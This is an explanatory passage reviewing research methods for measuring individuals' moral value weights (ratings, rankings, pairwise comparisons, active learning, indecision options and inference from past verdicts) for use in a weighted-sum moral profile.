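Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, had 307 people with lung cancer use points to weight five features of a treatment. After watching an instructional video, about 70% found the task easy or very easy. Among the Italian patients, five-year survival got an average weight of 0.33 from the points. Its weight was 0.43 when calculated from the same patients' rankings using centroid weights, and 0.63 when estimated from their choices between whole treatments.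 Veldwijk and colleagues suspect that people gave the less important features too many points because nothing in the task limited the total. They also asked 14 of the patients to divide 100 points, and the results were closer to those from the choices. The group was very small, but this suggests that dividing a fixed total, though less reliable, may sometimes be less biased.

Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, found flatter weights when 459 people with diabetes weighted seven features of glucose monitors. The average weights ranged only from 0.12 to 0.17, and over 55% of participants gave at least two features the same number of points. Participants rated swing weighting 3.85 out of 6 for ease of understanding, compared with 4.71 for choosing between devices. More people quit during the swing-weighting task (165) than during the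 choice task (101). The whole survey, including both tasks and other questions, took 19.2 minutes on average.

Whichello and colleagues also calculated centroid weights from the rankings, found that the averages were just as flat, and concluded that flatness is probably a feature of swing weighting itself. But averaging across people who ranked the features differently could also explain it. With seven features, each person's centroid weights must run from 0.37 down to 0.02. The averages could fall between 0.11 and 0.18 only if people's rankings differed greatly, whether because their priorities differed or because they answered carelessly. A flat average is therefore poor evidence of how flat any one person's weights are.

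Both studies used online surveys that people completed alone. Veldwijk and colleagues note that swing weighting was designed to be run by a trained facilitator, who can catch misunderstandings. Relying on facilitators would make it hard to collect thousands of profiles, though a language model could perhaps do some of their job.

### Habits that distort ratings

Most people consider honesty, fairness, loyalty and care important, so their ratings bunch near the top of the scale and the weights become more equal. In the expense case, if the other three values have the same rating, the verdict is against reporting only when loyalty's rating is more than 1.25 times theirs. Someone who rates honesty, fairness and care at 85 each will get the verdict to report even if they rate loyalty at 100.

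Dividing by the total doesn't remove this effect. Suppose one person rates loyalty at 40 and every other value at 20, while a second person, who uses the top of the scale, rates loyalty at 100 and every other value at 80. The gap is 20 points for both, but S is −0.12 for the first person and exactly zero for the second.

Five-point scales make the problem worse because the numbers attached to the labels are arbitrary. Someone might call loyalty "extremely important" and the other values "very important". If the developer codes the scale from 1 to 5, these answers become 5 and 4, and S is again zero. If the developer codes it from 0 to 4, they become 4 and 3, loyalty's weight rises from 0.29 to 0.31, and the verdict becomes "don't report the friend".

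Some people give every value the same rating. They may be careless or sincere, and a developer can't tell which from the ratings alone. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) attributes the problem to the popularity of the values and proposes paired comparisons, which take longer but are more reliable. A quicker fix is to have people pick their most and least important values before rating the rest, which spreads out the ratings.

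Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. It affects questions such as "Do you agree that loyalty is important?" and raises the ratings of all the values. Asking "How important is loyalty?" doesn't invite agreement, although people can still rate everything highly.

The wish to look good is harder to deal with because it affects some values more than others. Someone may overstate how much they care about honesty and understate how much they care about status. Ranking doesn't solve this, since people can put the most respectable value first. Anonymity may help, but people's stated priorities can still differ from how they act.

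### Ratings versus rankings

Researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether to measure values by rating or ranking. Rokeach favored ranking. The main argument for it, as Jacoby sets it out, is that people use values to choose between courses of action, so the importance of each value relative to the others is what matters. When people rate values, they consider them one at a time and can avoid comparing them.

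Supporters of ratings reply that rankings can create differences that aren't there. People who are torn between two values, or don't care about the difference, still have to put one first. Ratings allow ties, take less time and are easier to analyze. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) argued in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* that ratings are also more valid.

A 1980 survey experiment shows why the dispute is hard to settle. Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, used the US General Social Survey, in which some people ranked Kohn's 13 qualities and others rated them on a five-point scale. In the results for 973 parents in their working paper, *The Measurement of Values for Children*, the two methods put the qualities in almost the same order overall (rank correlation 0.966), and honesty came first in both.

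Rankings and ratings gave different results for how individuals' values were related. In the rankings, qualities linked to self-direction, such as curiosity and good judgment, were at the opposite end of a scale from those linked to conformity, such as obedience and neatness. In the ratings, parents who valued one group tended to value the other too, with a correlation of 0.68. The working paper suggests this was because some parents rated everything highly. But rankings exaggerate opposition, since moving one quality up always moves another down, even though parents can sincerely want a child to be both obedient and curious.

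Tests against outside information don't settle the matter either. In the same survey, characteristics such as education, occupation and religion explained 44% of the variation in parents' preference for self-direction over conformity when it was measured by rankings, but 27% when it was measured by ratings. Earlier work on Rokeach's values found that ratings predicted other things slightly better, while rankings were slightly more stable over time. Alwin and Krosnick returned to the disagreement in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, and Jacoby credits them with one of several corrections that bring ratings close to rankings.

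Individual rankings also contain a lot of error. Jacoby compared 652 Americans' rankings of freedom, equality, economic security, morality and social order with choices they had made a few weeks earlier among the same values. The median correlation was 0.70, but it was negative for 12% of people, and for six of them the order was almost reversed. Jacoby attributes most of these reversals to measurement error. But the rankings explained people's party identification better than the longer choice task did.

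A weighted sum uses only relative priorities, so a person's general tendency to rate things highly is noise, as supporters of rankings argue. But the sum also depends on how far apart the values are in importance, which a ranking leaves out. Rating every value against a top value fixed at 100 captures both the relative priorities and the distances between them, and still allows ties.

### When direct methods are good enough

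Sometimes a rank order is enough to settle the verdict. A researcher can check this by calculating S for each of the extreme sets of weights that fit the order. If all the results have the same sign, every set of weights with that order gives the same verdict, because its S is a weighted average of the extreme results.

| Values sharing the weight equally | S if the order is loyalty, honesty, fairness, care | S if the order is honesty, loyalty, fairness, care |
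|---|---|---|
| First only | −0.80 | +0.90 |
| First two | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| First three | +0.23 | +0.23 |
| All four | +0.05 | +0.05 |

Someone who ranks honesty first and loyalty second should report the friend whatever the exact weights are, so there is no need to ask them for numbers. For someone who ranks loyalty first, the order doesn't settle the case, and it's worth asking how much more they value loyalty than honesty. A developer can check which cases in a batch of past ones are settled by rankings alone and save the harder questions for the rest.

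Direct methods are also adequate for many group averages. In the study by van Til and colleagues, 60 students each weighted criteria using a five-point scale and one other task. When the researchers applied each method's weights to the same treatment, its average score was between 45% and 47% of the maximum. Individual students' weights were much less consistent. On average, their five-point ratings correlated 0.50 with their point allocations and 0.43 with their rankings. But the average correlation was only 0.53 even for students who used the five-point scale twice, once with the criteria in groups, so much of the disagreement might have appeared without any change of method. Each of these comparisons involved only 15 students.

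Browne, O'Boyle and colleagues (1997) tested a short direct weighting task for quality of life because the longer original procedure, which inferred weights from people's judgments, was impractical in many clinics and for people with cognitive impairments. Participants in *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making* found direct weighting less complex than PAPRIKA, a method based on pairwise choices, but they were less satisfied with it (2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.5) and felt less able to express which treatment they preferred.

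A sensible direct way to build one person's profile is to give them a short list of values with the stakes described for each. The person gives the most important value 100 and rates the others against it. The developer can then show them a close case and explain what their weights imply. If loyalty gets 100 and honesty, fairness and care get 75 each, the verdict in the expense case is not to report the friend, but if those three get 85 each, the verdict is to report. Few people can say whether 75 or 85 is right, so a case that depends on the difference needs a more direct question about the trade-off.

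## Asking people to choose between values or between cases

Someone who can't say whether honesty deserves 75 points or 85 may still know which of two wrongs is worse. Pairwise comparison builds a weight profile from many such choices. Some questionnaires pair the names of values, as in "Which matters more to you, honesty or loyalty?" Others pair concrete cases that involve different values, such as a lie that makes a stranger lose a job and a betrayal that makes a friend lose one.

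In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave 266 students every possible pair from a list of 19 offenses, ranging from vagrancy to homicide. The students underlined the more serious offense in each pair and had to pick one even if the two seemed equal. Thurstone then used the share of students who chose each offense over another to place the offenses on a scale of seriousness. If 90% of people call A worse than B, and 55% call B worse than C, A is further from B on the scale than B is from C. The scale predicted that 83% of the students would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did, though some predictions were off by as much as nine percentage points.

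Thurstone's scale had no natural zero, so he put vagrancy at zero for convenience. This doesn't affect comparisons between offenses, but it is a problem for weights, because a scale can put loyalty one unit above honesty without showing whether loyalty counts for 10% more or three times as much. People comparing the names of two values also have to imagine what is at stake, as they do when rating importance. Pairs of cases can avoid both problems, but somebody has to write the cases and score them.

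### From choices to weights

The standard way to analyze the answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option has a score β, and the gap between two scores sets the odds that a person picks one over the other:

ln(P(A)/P(B)) = β_A − β_B

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of choosing A and B. If A and B have equal scores, the person is equally likely to pick either. If A's score is one unit higher, the person picks A about 73% of the time.

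Suppose someone chooses honesty over loyalty in 7 out of 10 questions. The log-odds of choosing honesty are ln(7/3), or 0.85, and the standard error is √(1/7 + 1/3), or 0.69. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.2, which includes zero, so the order of the two values is still uncertain. With 21 out of 30, the log-odds would be the same, but the standard error would drop to 0.40, which is just enough to put honesty first with 95% confidence.

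When people choose between the names of two values, the log-odds measure how consistently they prefer one, not how much more it matters to them. A decisive person who considers loyalty slightly more important than honesty may choose loyalty every time. The estimated gap is then infinite, and any conversion into weights assigns honesty zero. Name pairs are therefore better for ranking values than for measuring the distances between them.

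The feature form of the model is better suited to weights. It describes each case by how far each value is at stake:

ln(P(A)/P(B)) = Σ β_F × (A_F − B_F)

Here F is a value, A_F and B_F are its stakes in the two cases, and β_F is how much it counts. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) uses the same structure, in which a person's answer depends only on the difference between the two options' features. A developer can get from answers to weights in five steps:

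1. Write pairs of cases that set values against each other, and score the stakes on the scale the model uses for relevance.
2. For each pair, subtract B's scores from A's.
3. Record which case the person chose.
4. Fit a logistic regression with no intercept, which finds the β values that make the recorded answers most probable.
5. Divide each β by their total so that the weights sum to 1, and keep the standard errors.

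In a small example, the question is always which of two wrongs is worse. Ten pairs set a lie with honesty at 1.0 against a betrayal with loyalty at 0.8, and the person calls the betrayal worse in six of them. In ten other pairs the betrayal is milder, at 0.5, and the person calls it worse in three. This gives two equations:

0.8 × β_L − β_H = ln(6/4) = 0.41

0.5 × β_L − β_H = ln(3/7) = −0.85

The solution gives loyalty a weight of about 4.2 and honesty about 2.9, so loyalty counts 1.42 times as much as honesty. If fairness and care weigh the same as honesty, this ratio is above the expense case's threshold of 1.25, so the verdict is not to report the friend.

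The first ten pairs test that threshold because a betrayal at 0.8 and a lie at 1.0 are equally bad when loyalty counts 1.25 times as much as honesty. Six out of ten is weak evidence, with log-odds of 0.41 and a standard error of 0.65. The developer learns that the verdict is uncertain and which question to ask more often, which a single rating of 75 or 85 would not show.

### How many questions it takes

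Comparing every pair in a list of n values takes n(n − 1)/2 questions. At ten seconds per question, six values would take 15 questions and two and a half minutes, 19 values would take 171 questions and nearly half an hour, and the 60 values that Russo and colleagues compiled would take 1,770 questions and nearly five hours. Asking about each pair once also isn't enough to show whether the person would answer the same way again.

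Showing three values at a time is more efficient. The choices that Jacoby compared with rankings came from ten screens, each showing three of the five values. People picked the most and least important of the three, which settled three pairs. Every pair appeared on three screens, and the value that won at least twice counted as the person's choice. If those choices are consistent, one value beats the other four, the next beats three, and so on down to zero. If two values beat the same number of others, the choices go in a circle, as when someone prefers freedom to equality, equality to morality and morality to freedom. Of 1,000 people in the survey, 812 completed all ten screens, but Jacoby still considered the task too long for routine use, and 19 values would need 969 screens.

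Another solution is to ask each person about only some of the pairs and have the model infer the rest. If someone's choices put honesty 0.5 above loyalty and loyalty 0.4 above care, honesty should be 0.9 above care. In principle, 18 pairs are enough to connect 19 values, but errors build up along the chain. If each of those two gaps has a standard error of 0.69, the inferred gap between honesty and care has a standard error of 0.98. Leaving out pairs therefore works better for a community, where different people can cover different pairs, than for one person.

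A scale inferred from many comparisons can also contradict people's direct answers about a pair. When Thurstone's students compared homicide with rape, 56% called homicide worse, but the scale built from all the comparisons ranked rape as slightly worse. Thurstone thought this might be chance. If a verdict depends on one particular pair of values, it is safer to ask people about that pair directly.

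The extra time seems to improve the measurements. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* reports a survey experiment that compared paired comparisons with rating scales modeled on those in the European Social Survey. Both versions used the same question stems, so wording is unlikely to explain the difference. The paired comparisons were more reliable and had higher construct validity, meaning they related to other measures more as theory predicts. A planned missing procedure makes the method usable with long lists. The experiment was exploratory and concerned the values of liberal democracy, so it is only indirect evidence about honesty and loyalty.

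### Choosing the next question

Active learning needs fewer questions because it chooses each one based on the answers so far. Suppose a person's answers are compatible with loyalty counting either 1.1 or 1.6 times as much as honesty. Asking them to compare a trivial lie with a terrible betrayal wouldn't help, because the answer would be the same at either ratio. Asking about a lie of severity 1.0 and a betrayal of severity 0.75 would help, because the person would judge the betrayal worse only if loyalty counted more than 1.33 times as much as honesty.

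Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested two versions of active learning on simulated people. One picks the pair closest to a tie under the current best estimate of a person's weights. The other, which is Bayesian, tracks many plausible sets of weights and picks the question expected to narrow them down most. They compared both with random questions, using 3 to 15 features and up to 50 questions. Active learning predicted the simulated people's choices more accurately than random questions did, as long as those people had fixed weights and answered without error.

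Active learning's advantage over random questions shrank or disappeared under conditions common in moral judgment. When people changed their priorities partway through, the Bayesian version recovered well with only five features. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both versions did about as well as random questions or worse, because they had picked questions to refine weights the person no longer held. Active learning also gained little when people followed if-then rules instead of adding up weights, or relied on information the questions left out.

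The Bayesian version of active learning still beat random questions when people weighed the options in a stable way but sometimes made mistakes when two were close. It rarely did so when people's weights varied from one question to the next. People do change some of their answers over repeated sessions, so a developer needs to know which kind of variation is involved before relying on active learning.

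Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers, or giving recent ones more influence, if people are likely to form their views as they answer. They also propose comparing active learning with a fixed set of questions that were informative about earlier participants. Profiles from a fixed set are easier to compare because everyone answers the same questions.

The most informative pair to ask about is often nearly a tie, but people answer near-ties least reliably. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) models how confident an answer is likely to be and looks for questions that are both informative and answerable. Its tests covered synthetic preferences, text summaries and robot tuning, so its value for moral questions is unknown.

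*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) uses a fixed number of questions to make the final treatment policy accurate, even if some weights remain imprecise. Clinicians compare pairs of treatment outcomes, which are drawn from real patient records to keep the questions realistic. The equivalent for a moral profile would be to collect the cases a model is likely to judge and ask only questions that could change a verdict. If someone's weight on loyalty is clearly above or below the level that would change the verdict in each of those cases, it doesn't need to be measured more exactly.

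### When importance depends on context

All of these methods assume that people add up considerations with fixed weights. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants first discussed which facts about a patient matter, then chose between two patients in each of three pairs and explained their reasoning. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained, number of dependents and time on the waiting list.

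Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise didn't treat a feature as a simple scale. One counted dependents as a yes-or-no matter, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. Two others thought that child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Several people ignored small differences before deciding. When the choice was hard, eight based it on a single prominent feature and four added up something like points. Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models, which use fixed weights, don't accurately capture how people make these decisions.

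Some of this evidence is compatible with fixed weights. Counting dependents as yes or no changes how the feature is scored, but its weight can stay the same. "Has young children" is a better feature than "number of dependents". One participant reported putting more weight on waiting time in the third comparison because the patients were closer on everything else. Fixed weights would have the same effect, since waiting time decides the comparison when the other differences are small.

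Ignoring small differences is harder to represent with a weighted sum, because several small differences can together change the total. Relying on one prominent feature also differs from adding up all the features. A developer can add product terms to the model, such as one that lowers the weight of loyalty when the friend has hurt somebody. But eight values have 28 possible pairs, and few people will answer enough questions to estimate a term for each. It makes more sense to add terms for one or two interactions that people mention when they explain their choices.

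The interviews also partly support using weights. People had a hierarchy of features, and many said that assigning weights was the strategy closest to their own. When the interviewers followed up, people could say which features counted for more but couldn't give precise numbers, so it is reasonable to infer the numbers from their choices. Four participants changed their minds about a feature or a preference during the conversation, so it would help to let people revise their early answers.

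### Priorities about the whole rule

A question about one case can fail to reveal what a person wants from a model's decisions as a whole. Flanigan and Si (2026) show in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that, as a result, a person's answers can leave out one of their priorities entirely.

Their simplest example has two people, Ann and Ben (the names are added here), and two identical goods to hand out, one at a time. An egalitarian wants each person to get one, so Ann should get the first good if Ben will get the second, and Ben should get it if Ann will get the second. If people are asked who should get the first good without specifying who will get the second, the two possibilities cancel out and equality has no effect on the answer.

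Now suppose the person also slightly favors family, with a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for equality, and Ann is their sister. Only family affects the answers, so the person picks Ann more often in both cases. A learner that assumes each case stands alone will conclude that only family matters and give Ann both goods. Under the person's weights, that outcome scores 0.10, while splitting the goods would have scored 0.95.

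Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out exactly in every comparison, no analysis can recover its weight from such comparisons, however many questions are asked. If it cancels only partly, the answers can be misleading. Someone who wants Ann to get slightly more than half of the goods will lean toward Ann in every choice, and a learner may infer that she should get everything.

How much this matters depends on the profile's purpose. Whether to report a friend's expense claims depends mostly on the details of that case, and a person can weigh honesty against loyalty within it. But the same person may want a company's model to treat junior and senior staff alike, or to avoid punishing one department more than others. Those priorities apply to the pattern of verdicts and won't show up in pairs of isolated cases, so a developer should ask about them separately, perhaps by showing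 people two sets of verdicts and asking which is fairer.

Flanigan and Si propose something similar, which they call priority-aware learning. People first describe in their own words how the rule should and shouldn't behave. The developer turns these descriptions into formal priorities and uses the answers to comparisons only to estimate their weights. Flanigan and Si haven't tested this with real participants, and translating a sentence about fairness into a formula could introduce errors. The method also can't recover the weight of a priority that cancels out completely unless the developer adds other kinds of questions.

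### Letting people say they can't decide

Like Thurstone's students, people in most pairwise studies have to choose even when they feel torn. The usual justification is that undecided people will choose at random and the errors will average out. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, found that this isn't what happens. They gave two groups the same 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. One group of 62 people could answer "flip a coin", and the other group of 60 had to pick a patient.

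The group that could choose a coin flip did so in 275 of its 930 answers. If undecided people chose at random when forced to pick a patient, the less popular patient in each pair should have received about 23% of the other group's choices. If the coin flips could be ignored, that share should have been 11%. The actual share was 17%, and its differences from both predictions were statistically significant.

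Forced choices can exaggerate minor considerations. When two patients were identical except that one had three alcoholic drinks a week and the other had four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly favored the lighter drinker. When they could flip a coin instead, most preferred to. A developer who saw only the forced answers would conclude that one extra drink a week matters a great deal to people.

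People also have different reasons for being undecided. McElfresh and colleagues collected 40 comparisons from each of 264 people, half of whom could choose the coin flip, and fitted several models to each person's answers. In one model people are undecided when the options are too similar, in another when both are too good to turn down, and in another when neither is better in every respect. Among the 106 people who used the coin flip at least once, the first explanation fitted best for 29, the second for 22, and the standard model, which has no specific account of indecision, for only five. But the estimated priorities were similar across models, with younger patients, lighter drinkers and people with more dependents given higher priority.

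Flanigan and Si distinguish indifference, when little is at stake on either side, from conflict, when a lot is at stake on both. Their model therefore keeps the support for each side separate. In the expense case, for a person who weights the values equally, honesty and fairness contribute 0.375 in favor of reporting, and loyalty and care contribute 0.325 against. The total is 0.70 and the difference is 0.05. In their first set of simulations, people are in conflict if the difference is less than a quarter of the total, so this person would be in conflict. So would the person who gives loyalty a weight of 0.4, with 0.30 in favor of reporting and 0.42 against. For both of them, "I can't decide" would be a more accurate answer than either verdict.

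The simulations also tested forced answers. When undecided, the simulated people flipped a coin, followed their top priority or favored whoever was most like themselves, while the learner assumed the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Most decisions were hardly affected, with an average loss of at most 2.6% of the value at stake, but the worst-case loss was between 17% and 39%. When people fell back on their top priority, the learner gave it about 0.13 too much weight. An error of that size would matter in the expense case, where 0.05 more on loyalty is enough to reverse the verdict.

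Letting people report indecision can also cut the number of questions. An answer of "I can't decide" shows that the two sides are close, which often narrows down the weights more than a choice does. With a moderate amount of indecision, a learner that used these reports brought the total error in five weights below 0.05 after about 25 questions. After 100 questions its error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced choices, even though the forced answers followed the learner's assumptions perfectly. Throwing away the undecided answers gave an error of 0.34. A single "can't decide" option worked almost as well as separate options for conflict and indifference, so the questionnaire can stay simple.

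These simulations assume that people report their indecision accurately. Flanigan and Si note that real people might overuse the option to avoid the effort of deciding, and that the benefit could be smaller if the questions were random. When people were undecided most of the time, forced choices did better, but only if people resolved their indecision without bias, which is unlikely. In transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews, Flanigan and Si found signs that the indecision is real, such as going back and forth or hedging, for 18 participants.

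A language model may not preserve this information by itself. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models could choose to flip a coin in kidney dilemmas but almost never did. If a developer tests a questionnaire on models instead of people, it could therefore look easier to answer than it is. A model could also turn a measured "undecided" into a firm verdict, unless the program treats values of S close to zero as undecided.

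### Where pairwise questions are most useful

Pairwise questions work best on a few close trade-offs. They prevent people from rating everything highly, and pairs of cases measure how much of one value a person would give up for another, which is needed to set the weights in a weighted sum. A developer can also check for errors by calculating a standard error for each weight, looking for circular choices and testing whether the fitted weights predict answers to pairs that weren't used to fit them. The developer could apply the same regression to judgments a person has already made, but new questions let the developer control which values conflict and how much is at stake.

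For one person and a list of about eight values, a practical approach is to start with quick ratings and use them to find cases where the verdict is close. The developer can then write 20 to 30 pairs of cases around the trade-offs in those cases and allow "I can't decide" as an answer. A few pairs should be random, to check whether the chosen questions have missed something. If the margin of error for loyalty's weight still includes the threshold where the verdict changes, the model should treat the case as undecided or ask the person about it directly.

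## Inferring weights from a person's past judgments

When someone has already judged a number of cases, a developer can estimate their weights without asking them new questions. Each verdict rules out the weights that would have produced the opposite one. But nobody chose those cases to distinguish the effect of one value from another, so even a long record can leave some weights almost unknown.

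### What a verdict rules out

Suppose a person decided not to report the friend in the expense case, and that honesty, fairness and care carry equal weight for them. The verdict flips when loyalty's weight reaches 0.294, so this person's weight for loyalty must be higher. In a second case the culprit is a more distant friend, so loyalty's relevance is 0.4 instead of 0.8, and everything else is the same. This time the person decides to report. The verdict here flips at 0.455, so their weight for loyalty must be between 0.294 and 0.455.

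For any case that differs only in loyalty's relevance r, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3r). Further verdicts narrow the range:

| Loyalty's relevance | Threshold | Verdict | Remaining range for loyalty's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.294 | Don't report | 0.294 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.455 | Report | 0.294 to 0.455 |
| 0.6 | 0.357 | Don't report | 0.357 to 0.455 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | Report | 0.357 to 0.400 |
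| 0.7 | 0.323 | Report | None |

A verdict narrows the remaining range only if its threshold falls inside it. If loyalty's relevance were 0.2, the threshold would be 0.625, and the first two verdicts would already imply that the person would report. Many past cases are similarly uninformative because most everyday decisions aren't close.

The estimate for loyalty also depends heavily on the assumption that the other values have equal weights. Without that assumption, care rather than loyalty could explain why the person protected the friend, and the first two verdicts would be consistent with any loyalty weight from just above 0 to 0.69. Estimating all four weights requires cases in which honesty, fairness and care vary too. If two values always rise and fall together, no number of verdicts will separate their weights.

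### When verdicts conflict

The last verdict in the table contradicts the third. The person reported a friend when loyalty's relevance was 0.7 but not when it was 0.6, and no single weight fits both. They may have changed their mind, made a mistake or noticed something the model didn't score. Dropping one of the verdicts would be arbitrary, so the developer needs a model in which people sometimes go against their own weights. The logistic regression used for pairwise choices also works here, with S in place of the difference between two cases:

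P(report) = 1/(1 + e^(−kS))

Here k measures how consistent the person is. The values that best fit all five verdicts are about 0.34 for loyalty's weight and 32 for k. They give an 83% chance that the person won't report in the original case. With only the first four verdicts, k would grow without limit, because a strict threshold fits them perfectly. Five verdicts are still far too few to rely on, because the standard error of the effect of loyalty's relevance is nearly as large as the effect itself.

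When there are many weights and few verdicts, pulling the estimates toward a sensible starting point helps. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, estimated ten weights per person from 20 choices between actions in everyday dilemmas. A language model listed reasons for choosing each action in many pairs, then condensed the reasons into ten dimensions, including moral integrity, social harmony and privacy. Weights fitted on these dimensions predicted choices left out of the fit 8.1 percentage points more accurately than weights fitted on ten random directions in the same numerical representation of the text. This suggests that a short list of meaningful considerations helps when data are scarce.

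Wojtowicz and colleagues also let some of the 450 participants correct the inferences. After each choice, the program showed three statements about what the choice implied, and the fit penalized weights that differed from the person's corrections. Accuracy rose by another 4.5 points when people could confirm or remove each statement, and by 2.3 points when they could regrade it on a five-level scale. The feedback helped most when the program had data from only a few choices. The best strength for the penalty differed between dilemmas and a parallel study of movies, so a new domain would need a small pilot.

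### Errors in the relevance scores

A fit like this treats the model's relevance scores as correct, so any consistent error in the scores distorts the weights. Suppose the model always gives loyalty half the relevance it should, scoring it at 0.4 and 0.2 in the first two cases. The same two verdicts would put loyalty's weight between 0.455 and 0.625. A weight of 0.5 would reproduce both verdicts, because the inflated weight makes up for the low scores. But if the developer later switched to a model that scored loyalty correctly, a weight of 0.5 would favor not reporting in the second case, where the person did report.

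*Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about units with an example of a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway, so the driver takes the highway even though it scores worse on efficiency. If another scorer halved all the sustainability scores, the totals would be −4.6 and −4.8, and the same weights would favor the city route.

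A developer should therefore record which model produced the scores behind a profile. Keeping the past cases and verdicts also helps, because they don't depend on any model and the developer can use them to refit the weights when the scorer changes. Random scoring errors cause a different problem by making the person look less consistent than they are, which lowers k.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues learn the scores from people as well as the weights. They first learn how far each option serves each value, then learn each person's weights from their choices. They recommend comparisons between options for the first step, because someone who always picks A over B and C reveals nothing about how they rank B against C.

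Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues tested a version of this for groups in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their simulated agents indicated which of two courses of action better served each value and which they preferred overall. In a firefighting simulation with 15 agents and five sets of weights, the method reproduced about 97% of the agents' overall preferences in comparisons held out for testing, although it usually found only four sets. In a driving simulation with 14 sets of weights, it reproduced about 91%. These agents really did have fixed weights, and each supplied 100 overall comparisons plus 100 for every value to start the learning, more than most people would answer. Both papers also assume that people broadly agree on what each value means, which fails in cases like the funeral clothes.

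### Choices with written reasons

A choice can fit several sets of weights, but the reason someone gives for it may show which value they had in mind. Liscio and colleagues combined choices and reasons from a 2020 survey on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them explained at least one of their choices, giving 3,229 written reasons. Annotators labeled the values in each reason, and the analysis used the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

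The algorithm starts with a grid of values and policies. A value counts as relevant to a policy if at least 20 reasons given for that policy mention it. Each person's score for a value is the total points they gave to the policies it is relevant to.

Suppose someone gives 50 points to residents organizing their own energy, 30 to the municipality taking the lead and 20 to large-scale generation in a few places. Cost-effectiveness and nature are relevant to all three policies, so each scores 100. The other three values, including self-determination, score 80 each. The person writes only one reason, which supports the residents' policy on grounds of self-determination. Because cost-effectiveness and nature ranked higher but went unmentioned, the algorithm treats them as irrelevant to that choice and subtracts the policy's 50 points from each, leaving both at 50. The other three values are still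 tied at 80, and the written reason breaks the tie in favor of self-determination. Another step, not needed in this example, handles reasons for different policies that imply opposite priorities. The result is a ranking, so a developer would still need a formula to turn it into weights.

To test the rankings, two evaluators read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. On the pairs where the evaluators agreed, the combined algorithm matched them 2.64 times as often as the points-only method did. This ratio overstates the improvement, because cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies and the points-only method therefore ranked it first, or tied for first, for everyone. Counting how often each value came up in a person's reasons did almost as well as the full algorithm. The evaluators also agreed on only 122 of the 269 pairs they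 both judged, and nobody asked the participants which values mattered more to them.

The second part of the method is meant to find the participants whose choices and written reasons give the most different rankings, and to check with them whether the program interpreted their reasons correctly. Liscio and colleagues simulated these conversations by looking up the annotators' labels, which they used to retrain the language model that detects values in the text. Picking participants this way worked about as well as picking them at random. One likely problem is that the method favored people who had written little over people who had contradicted themselves, because writing very little produces a ranking full of ties, which counts as very different from the ranking based on the person's points.

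The approach assumes that a value that influenced a choice will appear in the reason the person gives for it. Liscio and colleagues defend this assumption for public consultations, whose purpose is deliberation, and set aside the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that moral judgments come mostly from intuition. Haidt's view matters more for a moral profile than for a consultation, because if someone protects a friend on instinct and then writes about fairness, the written reason will make the profile worse at predicting what they do next.

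### Text profiles from past ratings

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* uses two language models, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns some of a person's past ratings into a text value profile, and the decoder uses the profile to predict the person's ratings of other items. The researchers trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half. They didn't train the encoder, partly to keep the profiles readable.

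They compared the profiles with demographic details and with the past ratings, which the decoder could read as examples. They measured how much each kind of information reduced the decoder's loss, a penalty that grows as the decoder gives the person's actual answer a lower probability. Suppose the average loss is 1.00 with no information about the rater, 0.80 with past examples and 0.85 with a profile. The examples reduce the loss by 0.20 and the profile reduces it by 0.15, so the profile preserves 75% of the usable information in the examples.

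The test covered six datasets:

| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | US survey questions | about 10,000 | 731,000 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Whether a comment is hate speech | 864 | 37,000 |
| DICES | Whether a chatbot conversation is toxic | 160 | 65,000 |
| ValuePrism | Moral judgments | about 4,500 | 199,000 |
| Habermas-Likert | UK political opinions | 259 | 3,100 |
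| Prism | Which chatbot reply is better | about 1,400 | 8,000 |

Past examples were generally the most informative. The profiles kept at least 70% of the information in those examples on the four large datasets, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the encoder. Demographics were more informative than the profiles only on OpinionQA, where political affiliation predicted many of the answers. Results for the two small datasets were too noisy to support strong conclusions.

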